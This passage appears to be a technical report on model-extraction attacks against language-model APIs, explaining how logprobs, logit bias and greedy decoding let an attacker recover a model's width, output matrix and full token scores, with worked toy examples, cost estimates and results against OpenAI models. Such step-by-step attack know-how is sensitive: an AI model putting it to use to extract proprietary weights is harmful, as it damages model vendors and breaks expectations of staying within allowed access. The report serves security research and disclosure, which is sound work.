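Finlayson and colleagues switched to a method that can only return ellipsoids. On a randomly initialized model without ε, it recovered the parameters with errors below 10⁻¹⁵. They then tested it on a trained language model with 1 million parameters, a hidden dimension of 64 and ε = 0.00001. Its estimates of the stretch, rotation and bias were close to the true values, though it consistently underestimated the stretch by a small amount, as one would expect if the points lie just inside the surface. More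 outputs improved the fit until the error from ε dominated.

This error should matter less in larger models. Finlayson and colleagues compared the lengths of normalized hidden vectors in a 64-dimensional model and a 4,096-dimensional Llama 3 model. The lengths clustered near the maximum in both models, and more tightly in the larger one.

The main obstacle is cost. If an API returns a fixed number of scores per request, the attacker needs a number of requests proportional to *h* to collect each output, and the fit needs about *h*²/2 outputs. Once the single-token prompts run out, the attacker must use longer ones. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, OpenAI's smallest available model, and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, whose width they had to estimate. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the outputs would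 cost over $16 million at gpt-4-turbo's prices.

The attacker would then have to fit the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues timed their implementation on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256 and extrapolated with a sixth-degree polynomial. They estimated that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they say this figure is only meant to give intuition. Graphics processors didn't help because of the memory required, and approximate methods ruined the accuracy.

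Finlayson and colleagues' conclusion that production models are out of reach is convincing for large models but less so for small ones. If the sixth-power law holds, a recovery that takes thousands of years at a width of 8,192 would take weeks or months at babbage-002's width of 1,536, and a $1,000 bill would deter few serious attackers. The conclusion also depends on known algorithms. Finlayson and colleagues benefit if recovery is hard, since they propose using the ellipsoid to test which model produced an output, but they concede that they cannot mathematically rule out a shortcut.

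### Below the last layer

Once the tester has *W* up to a rotation, they can also solve for the hidden vector behind each output, up to the same rotation. This vector is the output of the rest of the network, so the tester might try to recover the layer before *W* in the same way.

The attack needs a linear map from a small space into a large one. The feed-forward sublayer beneath *W* and the normalization multiplies the hidden vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back to the hidden vector. The nonlinear function rules out the linear algebra the attack relies on, and the sublayer's output has the same *h* dimensions as its input rather than more. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past the nonlinearity and invited others to look for one.

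In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Khilar argues that the outputs may lack the needed information and tests this on a toy network with a hidden dimension of 64. A fixed matrix maps eight numbers to each input, so the inputs lie in an eight-dimensional subspace. Each input then passes through a feed-forward sublayer with 32 neurons, normalization, and the output matrix.

The SVD finds 40 directions in this network's outputs but doesn't show that only eight numbers are varying. The sublayer bends the flat space, and a curved surface needs more dimensions to contain it, as a circle needs a plane although a single number gives the position of a point on it. Khilar detected the bending by estimating the dimension within small neighborhoods of the recovered hidden vectors, which was 7 to 8. In a control without the sublayer, the local estimate was 62 and the SVD found 64 directions, close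 together as they should be for a sphere. The outputs therefore do reveal that the layer below has a narrow, curved bottleneck.

Most of the sublayer's weights can't be recovered from the logits. Its first matrix has 32 × 64 = 2,048 entries, but its inputs lie within only eight of the 64 dimensions. Khilar changed the part of the matrix that acts on the other 56 (1,792 entries, or 87.5%), and the logits stayed the same to within about 10⁻¹⁴. The number of neurons is also uncertain, because adding two neurons that always cancel, with the same input weights and opposite output weights, gives a sublayer with 34 neurons and the same outputs.

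It is unclear how much of this carries over to real models, and Khilar leaves a theorem for realistic architectures open. The 87.5% figure follows from the choice of eight input dimensions out of 64, and would fall to zero if the inputs filled the whole space. Khilar cites evidence that learned representations have few intrinsic dimensions, but the hidden part of the weights depends on how many directions the inputs span, and in the toy network a curved eight-dimensional set spans 40. In a real transformer, many earlier layers have already curved the set of vectors that reaches the last sublayer. The cancelling neurons are a weaker objection, since an attacker would be satisfied with the smallest network that behaves identically.

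A more general difficulty is that the tester sees the sublayer's output but not its input. Two papers from 2026 avoid this difficulty by assuming the attacker can feed chosen vectors directly into part of a network. An ordinary API accepts only tokens, which the model converts into vectors from a fixed, secret list.

With that access, Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recover weights from a feed-forward sublayer. Each neuron curves the sublayer's output along the direction of its own input weights and leaves it flat in all perpendicular directions. By measuring how the output curves around one point, an attacker gets several mixtures of the same hidden directions and can separate them. On small image classifiers with 64-dimensional inputs and 128 neurons per sublayer, this took 8,193 queries. The recovered directions had an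 average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94 with the true ones, depending on the activation function, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack does not recover the order of the neurons or the sign of each direction.

Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access could arise when a company splits a model across machines and one sublayer can be called separately. The attack needs 2*h*² + 1 queries per measuring point, or about 34 million for a sublayer with 4,096-dimensional inputs. The attacker must also know the architecture and read the sublayer's raw output.

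*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single head of attention, the other main component of a transformer, can be recovered exactly. Its simplified model takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number. When the sequence has one vector, that vector's attention weight is 1, so the output reveals the head's output weights. With two vectors, softmax reduces to a function the attacker can invert, so each query gives a linear equation in the entries of the attention matrix. Recovering the head takes *d*² + *d* queries for vectors of length *d*.

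Real transformers run many heads in parallel and add up their results. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that this sum does not always determine the heads. If two heads have the same attention matrix, any split of their total output weights between them gives the same function. This counterexample requires identical attention matrices, so it doesn't show that the heads of a typical trained model are unrecoverable. The researchers find that the outputs do determine the parameters under the strong assumption that each head works in its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others. They leave the general case to future work.

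## Rebuilding all token scores from a few log-probabilities

Measuring the width and recovering *W* both require scores for more than *h* tokens per prompt, but the APIs that the 2024 papers studied returned only about five logprobs per request. Those APIs also accepted a logit bias, so a customer could push any token into the top five and collect scores for the whole vocabulary a few tokens at a time.

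If an API returned logits, a tester could recover every token's score by adding a large bias *B* to five tokens at a time, reading their scores and subtracting *B*. Carlini and colleagues begin with this scheme and explain why it fails on real APIs, which return logprobs. These differ from the logits by a constant that changes with the bias. In the toy model, the constant rises from 3.524 to 5.200 when token D has a bias of 5. Each request therefore has its own unknown constant, which the tester must remove before combining scores from different requests.

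### Comparing each token with the top token

Subtracting one logprob from another in the same response cancels the constant. Let *r* be the token with the highest logit when there is no bias. The tester adds *B* to some other token *i*, and the API returns logprobs for both:

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log S

yᵣ = zᵣ − log S

Here *S* is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. Subtracting the first line from the second and moving *B* to the other side gives

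zᵣ − zᵢ = yᵣ − yᵢ + B

The formula printed in the paper by Carlini and colleagues subtracts *B* when it should add it. In the toy model, with a bias of 5 on D, a top-2 API returns log-probabilities of −0.200 for D and −2.200 for C. Adding *B* gives a gap between C and D of −2.200 + 0.200 + 5 = 3, which matches their true logits of 3 and 0. Subtracting *B* would give −7.

Four requests recover the whole toy output:

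| Bias | Visible logprobs | Logit of C minus logit of the other token |
|---|---|---|
| None | C −0.524, B −1.524 | C − B = 1 |
| 5 on A | A −0.074, C −3.074 | C − A = 2 |
| 5 on D | D −0.200, C −2.200 | C − D = 3 |
| 5 on E | E −0.074, C −3.074 | C − E = 2 |

If the tester sets C to 0, the other logits are −2 for A, −1 for B, −3 for D and −2 for E. Subtracting the average gives −0.4, 0.6, 1.6, −1.4 and −0.4 for A through E, the same centered values that the full logits give. Only the common shift is missing, and no bias method can find it in exact arithmetic. However, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding during the addition of the bias can expose it.

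The bias has to be large enough for the token to appear in the API's output. In the toy model, D needs a bias of more than 2 to overtake B. A very large bias reduces accuracy only slightly. At 100, the maximum that OpenAI allowed, D's logprob would be almost 0 and C's would be −97, and the formula would still give 3. If the API sends 32-bit numbers, a value near −97 is accurate to about five decimal places.

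A top-5 API returns logprobs for the reference token and four others, so each request yields four new scores. An API that returns *k* logprobs yields *k* − 1 scores per request. With *k* = 5, scoring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the width of a model with *h* = 4,096 takes about 1,025 requests per prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues independently arrived at the same method, which they call numerically stable. They also compute the token's original logprob by adding the reference token's logprob from the request without a bias. For D, this gives −0.200 − 5 + 2.200 − 0.524 = −3.524, as in the first table of this report.

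### Using every visible place

The reference token takes up a visible place in every response, but a tester can in theory do without it. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* uses a token's odds, which are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens. A bias of *B* multiplies the odds by exp(*B*), because it multiplies the exponential of that token's score and leaves the others unchanged. D's original odds are 1 to 32.9. A bias of 5 multiplies them by 148.4, which gives 4.51 to 1, or a probability of 81.8%. The logarithm of that probability is the −0.200 that the API returned. The tester can run the calculation backwards to get D's original 2.9% from that one number.

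With *k* biased tokens in view, let *s* be the sum of their returned probabilities. The original probability of each token is then

pᵢ = pᵢ′ / (exp(B) · (1 − s) + s)

where pᵢ′ is the returned probability. The term 1 − *s* is the probability left for all the tokens that have no bias. Removing the bias makes those tokens exp(*B*) times heavier relative to the biased ones, and the denominator accounts for this.

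Suppose the tester gives A and D a bias of 5 in the same request. The top-2 API returns probabilities of 69.3% and 25.5%, so their sum *s* is 0.948 and the denominator is 148.4 × 0.0519 + 0.948 = 8.65. Dividing each probability by 8.65 gives the correct original values, 8.0% for A and 2.9% for D, with one request instead of two.

The formula fails when the bias is large. At a bias of 20, the tokens without a bias have a combined probability of only 0.000000017. Neighboring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so *s* rounds to exactly 1 and the information in 1 − *s* is lost. The formula then returns 73% for A instead of 8%. This error is called catastrophic cancellation. A small bias avoids it but may not raise the token's score enough for the API to return it.

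Carlini and colleagues mention two ways others dealt with this. Chiu's software *openlogprobs* starts with a small bias for the whole vocabulary, raises it step by step, and at each step queries only the tokens that have not yet appeared. Hayase and colleagues already had an estimate of each token's logprob from their application, so they could choose a bias that just offset it.

The same algebra also works when the tester can't fully control the biases or which tokens come back. If the unknowns are the exponentials of the logits, every returned logprob gives one linear equation, whatever the biases were. Logprobs determine the logits only up to a common shift, so the tester sets one unknown to 1 and needs at least *l* − 1 equations for the rest. Extra equations improve the accuracy because a least-squares fit averages out some of the rounding error. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used nearly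 the same system in their earlier attack on text classifiers.

Someone who wants only the most likely tokens can use a negative bias instead. Finlayson lowers the scores of tokens whose logprobs are already known, so that the API returns the next most likely ones. After the first toy request, the tester knows C and B, which together have a probability of 81%. A bias of −10 on both makes A and E the top tokens, at 42.2% each. Multiplying 42.2% by the remaining 19% gives their original probability of 8.0% each. This method suits applications that need the top few hundred candidates, but not rank measurements, which need the same tokens for every prompt. OpenAI's API also accepted biases for at most 300 tokens per request.

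### One visible logprob and a bias of −1

The top token's logprob depends on every other token's score, because all the scores contribute to the softmax total. Adding a bias *b* to token *i* multiplies that total by 1 + (exp(*b*) − 1) · pᵢ, and the top token's logprob falls by the logarithm of this factor. When D gets a bias of 5, C's logprob falls from −0.524 to −2.200. The tester could work out D's probability from that fall without seeing D's logprob.

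In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already used the change in the top token's logprob to recover full outputs from APIs that return two logprobs. They wanted these outputs to reconstruct hidden prompts. Their method took one request per token, plus one without a bias, and needed a bias large enough to make the chosen token overtake the top one.

Carlini and colleagues show that much less will do. They imagine a vendor that has restricted its API to one visible logprob and to biases of either 0 or −1, which they think is tighter than any practical service would choose. The tester sends the prompt once without a bias and once with −1 on token *i*, and reads the top token's logprob each time. If these are *y* and *y*′, then

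pᵢ = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (exp(−1) − 1)

In the toy model, a bias of −1 on D raises C's log-probability from *y* = −0.5237 to *y*′ = −0.5049. The difference *y* − *y*′ is −0.0188, and its exponential minus 1 is −0.0186. Dividing by e^−1 − 1 = −0.632 gives D's probability, 0.029. After the initial request, each further token takes one request.

The top token's logprob changes by only about 0.63 times the tested token's probability. With 100,000 tokens, the average probability is 0.00001, which changes the top logprob by 0.0000063. That is about a hundred times the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers near −0.5, so the tester gets roughly two significant digits. Most tokens are much rarer than average, and a token with a probability of one in a billion doesn't visibly change the top logprob.

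### Several positions per request

Vendors charge by the token and limit requests per minute, so the number of tokens determines an attack's price and the number of requests determines how long it takes. The reference-token method needs at least two tokens per request, one in the prompt and one in the output. Carlini and colleagues report that gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead, so a request that recovered four scores used nine tokens, or 2.25 per score.

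A longer output spreads this overhead over more scores, since the API returns logprobs for every token that the model generates. But every batch of four tokens needs the same sequence of prompts, and changing the biases could change the generated text. Carlini and colleagues therefore force the model to repeat one token. They give that token a large bias and give the four tokens they want to read a smaller one, which is large enough for the four to appear in the returned logprobs but too small for the model to generate any of them. Each repetition extends the prompt by one token, so every position yields four scores for a new prompt, measured relative to the forced token.

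In the toy model, suppose the request adds a bias of 10 to A and 5 to D. The first prompt has the hidden vector (1, 2), and the API returns a logprob for A that is 6 higher than D's. Subtracting the bias difference of 5 leaves A's logit 1 above D's. The model then emits A, which is appended to the prompt. If the hidden vector for this longer prompt is (2, 1), A's logprob at the second position is 4 higher than D's, so A's logit is 1 below D's. Both differences match those computed from *W*, so one request gives correct logit differences for two prompts.

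With *m* repetitions, a top-5 API gives 4*m* scores per request, and each score uses (1 + *m* + overhead) / (4*m*) tokens. With an overhead of seven tokens, 50 repetitions give 200 scores per request at 0.29 tokens each, compared with four scores at 2.25 tokens each for a single repetition. Prompts that differ only in how often they repeat a token may produce similar hidden vectors, which would make some directions weak. A tester could reduce this risk by varying the starting prompt. Carlini and colleagues used this version in their tests on OpenAI's models.

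An even simpler method used to work. OpenAI's API could return logprobs for prompt tokens as well as generated ones, so a single long prompt gave scores at each of its positions. OpenAI removed that option before the 2024 papers appeared.

### Precision and cost

To compare the methods, Carlini and colleagues recovered logits with each one and counted how many bits, on average, matched the true values. The last column below applies their request counts to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

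| Method | Visible logprobs | Bits of precision | Requests per score | Requests per full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| All five places | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |

A 32-bit number holds 24 significant bits, and the reference-token method recovers nearly all of them. Using all five places should have needed 0.2 requests per score. In practice it needed more than three times that, because cancellation forced the researchers to adjust the bias and ask again, and it still lost half the bits. The method with a bias of −1 is accurate to about one part in 70. Carlini and colleagues note that it may need extra requests to match the others' accuracy.

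Larger errors shrink the drop in the singular values that marks the width, and can hide weak directions like those in GPT-2 Small.

The vendor's number format also limits the precision a tester can reach. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identify this format from a single response by searching for the common shift that turns all the logprobs back into numbers that a given format can represent. Adding 3.524 to the toy logprobs, for example, makes them all whole numbers. Twenty logprobs were enough to tell four formats apart. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. In BF16, logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so even a perfect reconstruction would return coarse scores for those models. Coarse scores don't necessarily prevent a tester from measuring the width, since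 Carlini and colleagues got the right width for open models that ran in another 16-bit format.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting enough full outputs to describe the whole output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and five visible logprobs. Their estimate was $512 for the reference-token method and $410 for the method that uses all five places. The lower figure assumes 20,000 requests per output. At the rate that Carlini and colleagues measured, the second method would cost more than the reference-token method.

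### When identical requests give different answers

All of these calculations assume that the same request always returns the same logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues found that this was not true of OpenAI's API. They suggest that OpenAI may run several copies of a model on different hardware, with slightly different results, and send each request to one of them at random. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), logprobs from language models are usually non-deterministic, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

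Suppose a second copy of the toy model computes the hidden vector (1.01, 2) instead of (1, 2). Its logits for C and D are 3.01 and 0.02, a gap of 2.99 instead of 3. If the tester takes D's score from this copy and the others from the first, the rule D = 2A − B no longer holds exactly. The combined output can then raise the measured width, as any corrupted output can.

Finlayson and colleagues tell the copies apart by the gap between the logprobs of the top token and the runner-up, which they leave without a bias. A bias on other tokens shifts both logprobs by the same amount, so the gap depends only on which copy answered. In the toy model, the gap between C and B is 1.00 for the first copy and 1.01 for the second. The tester groups the responses by this gap and assembles an output only from responses that came from the same copy.

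This uses up a second visible place, so each request yields *k* − 2 scores. With *n* equally likely copies, the tester also sends each batch *n* times on average to reach the right copy. The total is about *n* · *l* / (*k* − 2) requests per output. For the gpt-3.5-turbo example with four copies, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this raises the number of requests from 25,000 to 133,000 and the price of the output space from $512 to $2,724.

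The approach works only if there are few copies and each one is consistent. If every request produced new random variation, no gap would recur, so the responses could not be sorted by it. Methods that compare two separate responses are even more fragile. In the toy example, switching copies moves C's logprob by 0.0035, about a fifth of the change that a bias of −1 on D produces. For a real token with a probability of 0.00001, the difference between copies could be hundreds of times larger than the change the bias produces.

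### Later outputs from about *h* scores

Once the tester has *h* independent full outputs, any further output is a combination of them, and finding the combination takes only about *h* scores. Suppose the tester has the toy outputs for the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a new prompt shows A and B each 3 below C. In the first known output, A is 2 below C and B is 1 below, and in the second, A is 1 below and B is 2 below. The new output must therefore be the sum of the two. D is 3 below C in the first and equal to C in the second, so the tester can work out that D is 3 below C for the new prompt without requesting its score. The same calculation puts E 6 below C.

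Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the requests needed per output from tens of thousands to about 800. The first *h* outputs still need the full number of requests, and an output filled in this way doesn't help measure the width, because it lies in the known space by construction. The method helps people who need many outputs from the same model, such as those training an imitation of it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an attack on hidden prompts that needs, at each generated position, the logprobs of only as many fixed tokens as the model has hidden dimensions.

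### How OpenAI closed this route

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI changed its API so that a logit bias no longer affects the top logprobs. If a toy API made the same change, a bias of 5 on D would make it emit D, but it would still list C at −0.524 and B at −1.524. D's logprob would never appear and C's would not change, so none of the methods above would work. The bias would still affect which token is emitted, however, and under greedy decoding a slower method can rebuild the scores from the emitted tokens alone.

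## Rebuilding token scores when log-probabilities are withheld

Even if an API returns no logprobs, a tester can raise one token's bias until the model emits that token under greedy decoding. The smallest bias that achieves this equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's logit.

In the toy model, the prompt with the hidden vector (1, 2) gives C a logit of 3 and D a logit of 0. With a bias of 2.9 on D the API emits C, and with a bias of 3.1 it emits D. Neither response contains a number, but together they show that the gap between the two logits is more than 2.9 and less than 3.1.

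### One token at a time

Binary search finds the gap quickly. The tester tries the middle of the range that must contain the gap, keeps the half that fits the emitted token, and repeats. If the tester knows only that D's gap lies between 0 and 10, the first five requests give:

| Bias on D | Emitted token | The gap lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | D | 0 and 5 |
| 2.5 | C | 2.5 and 5 |
| 3.75 | D | 2.5 and 3.75 |
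| 3.125 | D | 2.5 and 3.125 |
| 2.8125 | C | 2.8125 and 3.125 |

The midpoint of the last range is 2.97, which is 0.03 below the true gap. Ten more requests would shrink the range to 0.0003.

Morris and colleagues published this method in 2023. Their version doesn't need a starting range because it doubles a small bias until the API emits the token, then searches below that value. If the bias on token D starts at 1, the API emits C at 1 and 2 and D at 4, so the search begins with the range 0 to 4. It could begin at 2, because that bias has already failed. The searches for different tokens are independent, so a tester can run them all at once.

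Recovering the scores of all tokens for one prompt takes a separate binary search for each token. Narrowing a range of 100, the largest bias that OpenAI accepted, to 0.000001 takes 27 requests. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 2.7 million requests per prompt, compared with 25,000 for the reference-token method when the API returns logprobs.

Morris and colleagues tested binary search against the simpler method of counting how often each token appears in random samples. On a local copy of Llama 2 that simulated an API without logprobs, binary search extracted useful scores in fewer requests. They attribute this to the information in very unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion samples, but binary search can measure its gap from the most likely token in 27 requests.

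If the API still returns the top token's logprob, the tester can subtract each gap from it to get the other tokens' logprobs. C's logprob is −0.524 in the toy model, so D's is −0.524 − 3 = −3.524. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes this step for OpenAI's API, although its printed formula adds the bias instead of subtracting it.

Raising a token's bias can't make it win if its gap is larger than the largest allowed bias. In that case, the tester can also lower the leading tokens. If the toy API capped biases at 2, the tester could put −1.5 on both C and B. C would still lead, at 1.5, and D would win once its own bias passed 1.5. The amount taken from C and the amount added to D sum to the gap of 3. Carlini and colleagues note that this method can reach gaps of up to twice the cap, but with their prompts, every token's gap was already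 within the cap for most models.

Small differences between copies of a model cause only small errors in a binary search. If the gap between C and D is 3.00 in one copy of the toy model and 2.99 in another, they give different results only for biases between those two values, so the search still ends close to both.

### Many tokens per request

A search on one token learns only whether that token won. Carlini and colleagues learn more by biasing many tokens in the same request. If the model emits token *k*, its biased logit is at least as high as every other token's, so one response gives an inequality for each other token *j*:

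zₖ + bₖ ≥ zⱼ + bⱼ

Suppose the tester gives A, B, D and E a bias of 5. Their logits become 6, 7, 5 and 6, C stays at 3, and the API emits B. B is therefore at most 5 below C, and A, D and E are no higher than B. If the tester then puts a bias of 0.5 on B alone, the API emits C, so B is at least 0.5 below C. Since A, D and E are no higher than B, they are also at least 0.5 below C, although the second request did not bias them.

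Carlini and colleagues combine all the inequalities so far to calculate the lowest and highest value each gap can still have, then choose the next biases from these ranges. Because each inequality limits the difference between just two logits, this is the same as finding shortest paths through a network in which tokens are points and inequalities are links. For 300 tokens, the most OpenAI allowed in one request, the calculation takes about as long as an API response. The tester works through the vocabulary in batches of this size, including the top token in each as a common reference.

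Setting each bias to the midpoint of its token's range, as in binary search, wastes many requests. Each token in the batch then has about an even chance of beating the reference token, so with 300 tokens the reference almost never wins, and the responses rarely show directly that the other tokens lie far below it. Carlini and colleagues instead chose smaller biases that give the reference token the same chance of winning as an average token. For the four toy tokens with ranges of 0 to 10, the bias would be 3.3 instead of 5. If every gap in the range is equally likely, this raises the reference token's chance of winning from 1 in 16 to 1 in 5.

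They measured all three versions the same way as the methods that read logprobs. The last column applies their results to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | Bits of precision | Requests per score | Requests per full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search on one token | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

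Balanced biases give 2.5 times as many bits of precision as the one-token search, using about a third as many requests. They still take 15 times as many requests as the reference-token method, which is more precise, at 23 bits.

Combining inequalities makes the method more sensitive to inconsistent API responses. If two copies of a model have slightly different logits, their responses can contradict each other, and then no set of logits satisfies all the inequalities. Carlini and colleagues' proof that the method works assumes that the true logits always satisfy them.

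### The minimum number of requests

Carlini and colleagues also calculated how much better any such method could be. Suppose each logit can lie anywhere in a range of width *B*, and the tester wants to know it to within ε. There are about *B*/ε values to tell apart, which takes log₂(*B*/ε) bits of information. For *l* independent logits, the total is *l* times as large. Each response names one of *l* tokens, so it carries at most log₂(*l*) bits. The tester therefore needs at least

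l · log₂(B/ε) / log₂(l)

requests. If the API accepts biases for only *N* tokens at a time, Carlini and colleagues replace log₂(*l*) with log₂(*N*), which roughly doubles the minimum for *N* = 300 and a vocabulary of 100,000.

In the toy model, five binary-search steps per token give 5 bits for each of the four gaps, or 20 bits in total. Each response is one of five tokens, so it provides at most 2.32 bits. Any method therefore needs at least nine requests to get the same 20 bits, compared with twenty requests for four separate searches.

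For 300 biased tokens, a range of 100 and 18 bits of precision, the minimum is (6.64 + 18) / 8.23, or 3.0 requests per score. The best version took 3.7, about a quarter more.

This comparison is only approximate because the formula uses the largest allowed error, while the table gives the average number of bits on which the true and recovered logits agree. The one-token search reached 7.2 bits in ten requests, but narrowing a range of 100 to an error of 2^−7.2 would take fourteen. Either the tests started from a narrower range or the difference between the two measures explains the gap.

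The formula also assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real logits probably cluster around a typical value. If so, each logit carries less information than the formula assumes, and a method that exploited this could need fewer requests. Independence is even less realistic, because a language model's logits can vary in only *h* independent directions.

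### Reusing a known output space

Finlayson and colleagues point out that their shortcut for later outputs, which fills in a new output from about *h* of its scores, also works when the scores are inferred from emitted tokens. The logprob-free methods then need far fewer queries for each later output.

Suppose the tester has the toy outputs for the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1). A new prompt produces the hidden vector (3, 1), which the tester can't see, and the API emits D. Using binary searches, the tester finds that C scores 1 below D, A scores 2 below and B scores 4 below. Relative to C, D is at 1, A is at −1 and B is at −3.

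| Token | Known output for (1, 2) | Known output for (2, 1) | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − C | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| B − C | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| D − C | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| E − C | −2 | −4 | not measured |

The tester writes the new output as *x* times the first known output plus *y* times the second. The rows for A and B give the equations −2x − y = −1 and −x − 2y = −3, so x = −1/3 and y = 5/3. For D, this combination gives 1, which matches the value found by search. For E, it gives the correct value, 2/3 − 20/3 = −6, without a search.

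Whether the tester can recover the remaining scores depends on which tokens they measure. If they had measured only B and E relative to C, the second score would have added no information, because E − C is always twice B − C. The equations would not have had a unique solution, and D would have remained unknown. Even when there is a unique solution, tokens with similar rows in *W* magnify measurement errors. *Better Language Model Inversion* had this problem with the first *h* tokens of the vocabulary and got better results with *h* + 100 random ones.

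For gpt-3.5-turbo, the same paper estimates that about 4,600 token scores are enough, rather than all 100,277. Without logprobs, each score takes several requests. For a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.000001, binary search takes about 109,000 requests per new output, compared with 2.7 million to score the whole vocabulary. Balanced biases would take about 15,000 at the rate Carlini and colleagues measured.

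### The cost of the first outputs

These savings begin only after the tester has collected the first *h* outputs in full. The table gives all of Finlayson and colleagues' estimates for their gpt-3.5-turbo example (100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096), with a maximum bias of 100:

| Method | Requests per output | Price of the output space |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search without logprobs | 800,000 | $16,384 |
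| All five visible places | 20,000 | $410 |
| Reference token | 25,000 | $512 |
| Reference token, four differing copies | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Known output space | 800 | none given |

Each price in the table is for the requests needed to collect 4,096 outputs, at half a cent per thousand requests. The last row has no price because the tester has to collect the output space by one of the other methods.

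The figure of 800,000 requests for binary search appears to be too low. It equals 100,000 × 8, where 8 is the base-10 logarithm of 100 / 0.000001. Each request halves the range, so the logarithm should be base 2, which gives 26.6. The total is then about 2.66 million requests per output and, at the same price per request, about $54,400 for the output space.

Balanced biases would reduce this to about $7,600, if a request with 300 biases costs the same as a request with one. The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the price. At 1,000 requests per second, collecting the output space would take about four months with binary search and 18 days with balanced biases. These figures are all calculated rather than measured. Carlini and colleagues used a method that reads logprobs on production models, partly because the alternatives would have cost much more.

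Reuse saves requests only when the tester wants more than 4,096 outputs. With the reference-token method, 10,000 outputs take 250 million requests without reuse and about 107 million with it. For 100,000 outputs, reuse cuts the total from 2.5 billion to about 180 million. Finlayson and colleagues note that one tester could collect the output space and publish it, so that everyone else would need only the smaller number of requests per output. They conclude that a vendor can't rely on the inefficiency of logprob-free methods for protection. Their argument holds as long as the vendor leaves the output matrix *W* unchanged, because a new matrix generally has a new output space.

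A tester who wants only the width needs far fewer requests. Collecting about 4,096 scores for each of about 4,096 prompts takes about 62 million requests with balanced biases, which cost about $310 at the same price.

### Finding the common shift through rounding

All these methods recover only the gaps between logits, not their common shift. The rounding effect that Chen and Gong found can reveal the shift from the emitted tokens alone. Computers store numbers with limited significant digits, so the steps between large numbers are larger than those between small ones.

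If the toy API keeps three significant digits, numbers just below 10 come in steps of 0.01 and numbers just above 10 in steps of 0.1. If the model adds 5 to every logit, C has 8 and D has 5. Biases of 2 on C and 5.03 on D give 10 and 10.03, and the second sum rounds to 10.0. If the API resolves ties in favor of C, it emits C. If the model adds 4.9 instead, the sums are 9.9 and 9.93, which need no rounding, so the API emits D. Both versions of the model have the same probabilities, but this one request distinguishes them.

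In 32-bit arithmetic, the step size doubles at each power of two. Chen and Gong's method first measures the gap between two tokens' logits by binary search and determines which token wins a tie. It then uses requests like the one above to find how far the higher logit is from a power of two. For positive logits, this takes at most 52 requests in total if the tester knows a suitable range containing the logit. That logit and its gaps to all the others give the model's original logits.

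Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 public models from seven families. They also tested an extended version on Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, and it succeeded on all 128 inputs in each of three widely used serving programs.

Recovering the shift also gives the column averages of *W*, which the gaps don't determine. Someone who only wants to copy the model's behavior doesn't need these averages. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong recovered the complete output matrix of a small pretrained model, up to an invertible matrix, from emitted tokens alone. The model had a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64, and the error was about one millionth in the units of the weights.

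The method also requires very stable logits. Neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 32 are about 0.000002 apart, so differences between copies of a model, like the ones Finlayson and colleagues suspected at OpenAI, could easily hide the effect. Chen and Gong extended their method to tolerate some wrong tokens in the responses, but only if the underlying logits stay fixed.

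## What was recovered from production models

Carlini and colleagues ran their attack on five production models that OpenAI was serving at the start of 2024. Three were small models (ada, babbage and babbage-002), and the other two were the instruct and 1106 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers chose these five because they had advance permission to attack no other production models. They also name GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as models whose APIs had the necessary features, but they report no measurements of either.

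For all five models they rebuilt the token scores with the reference-token method, reading several positions per request.

### The five widths

| Model | Width | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 |

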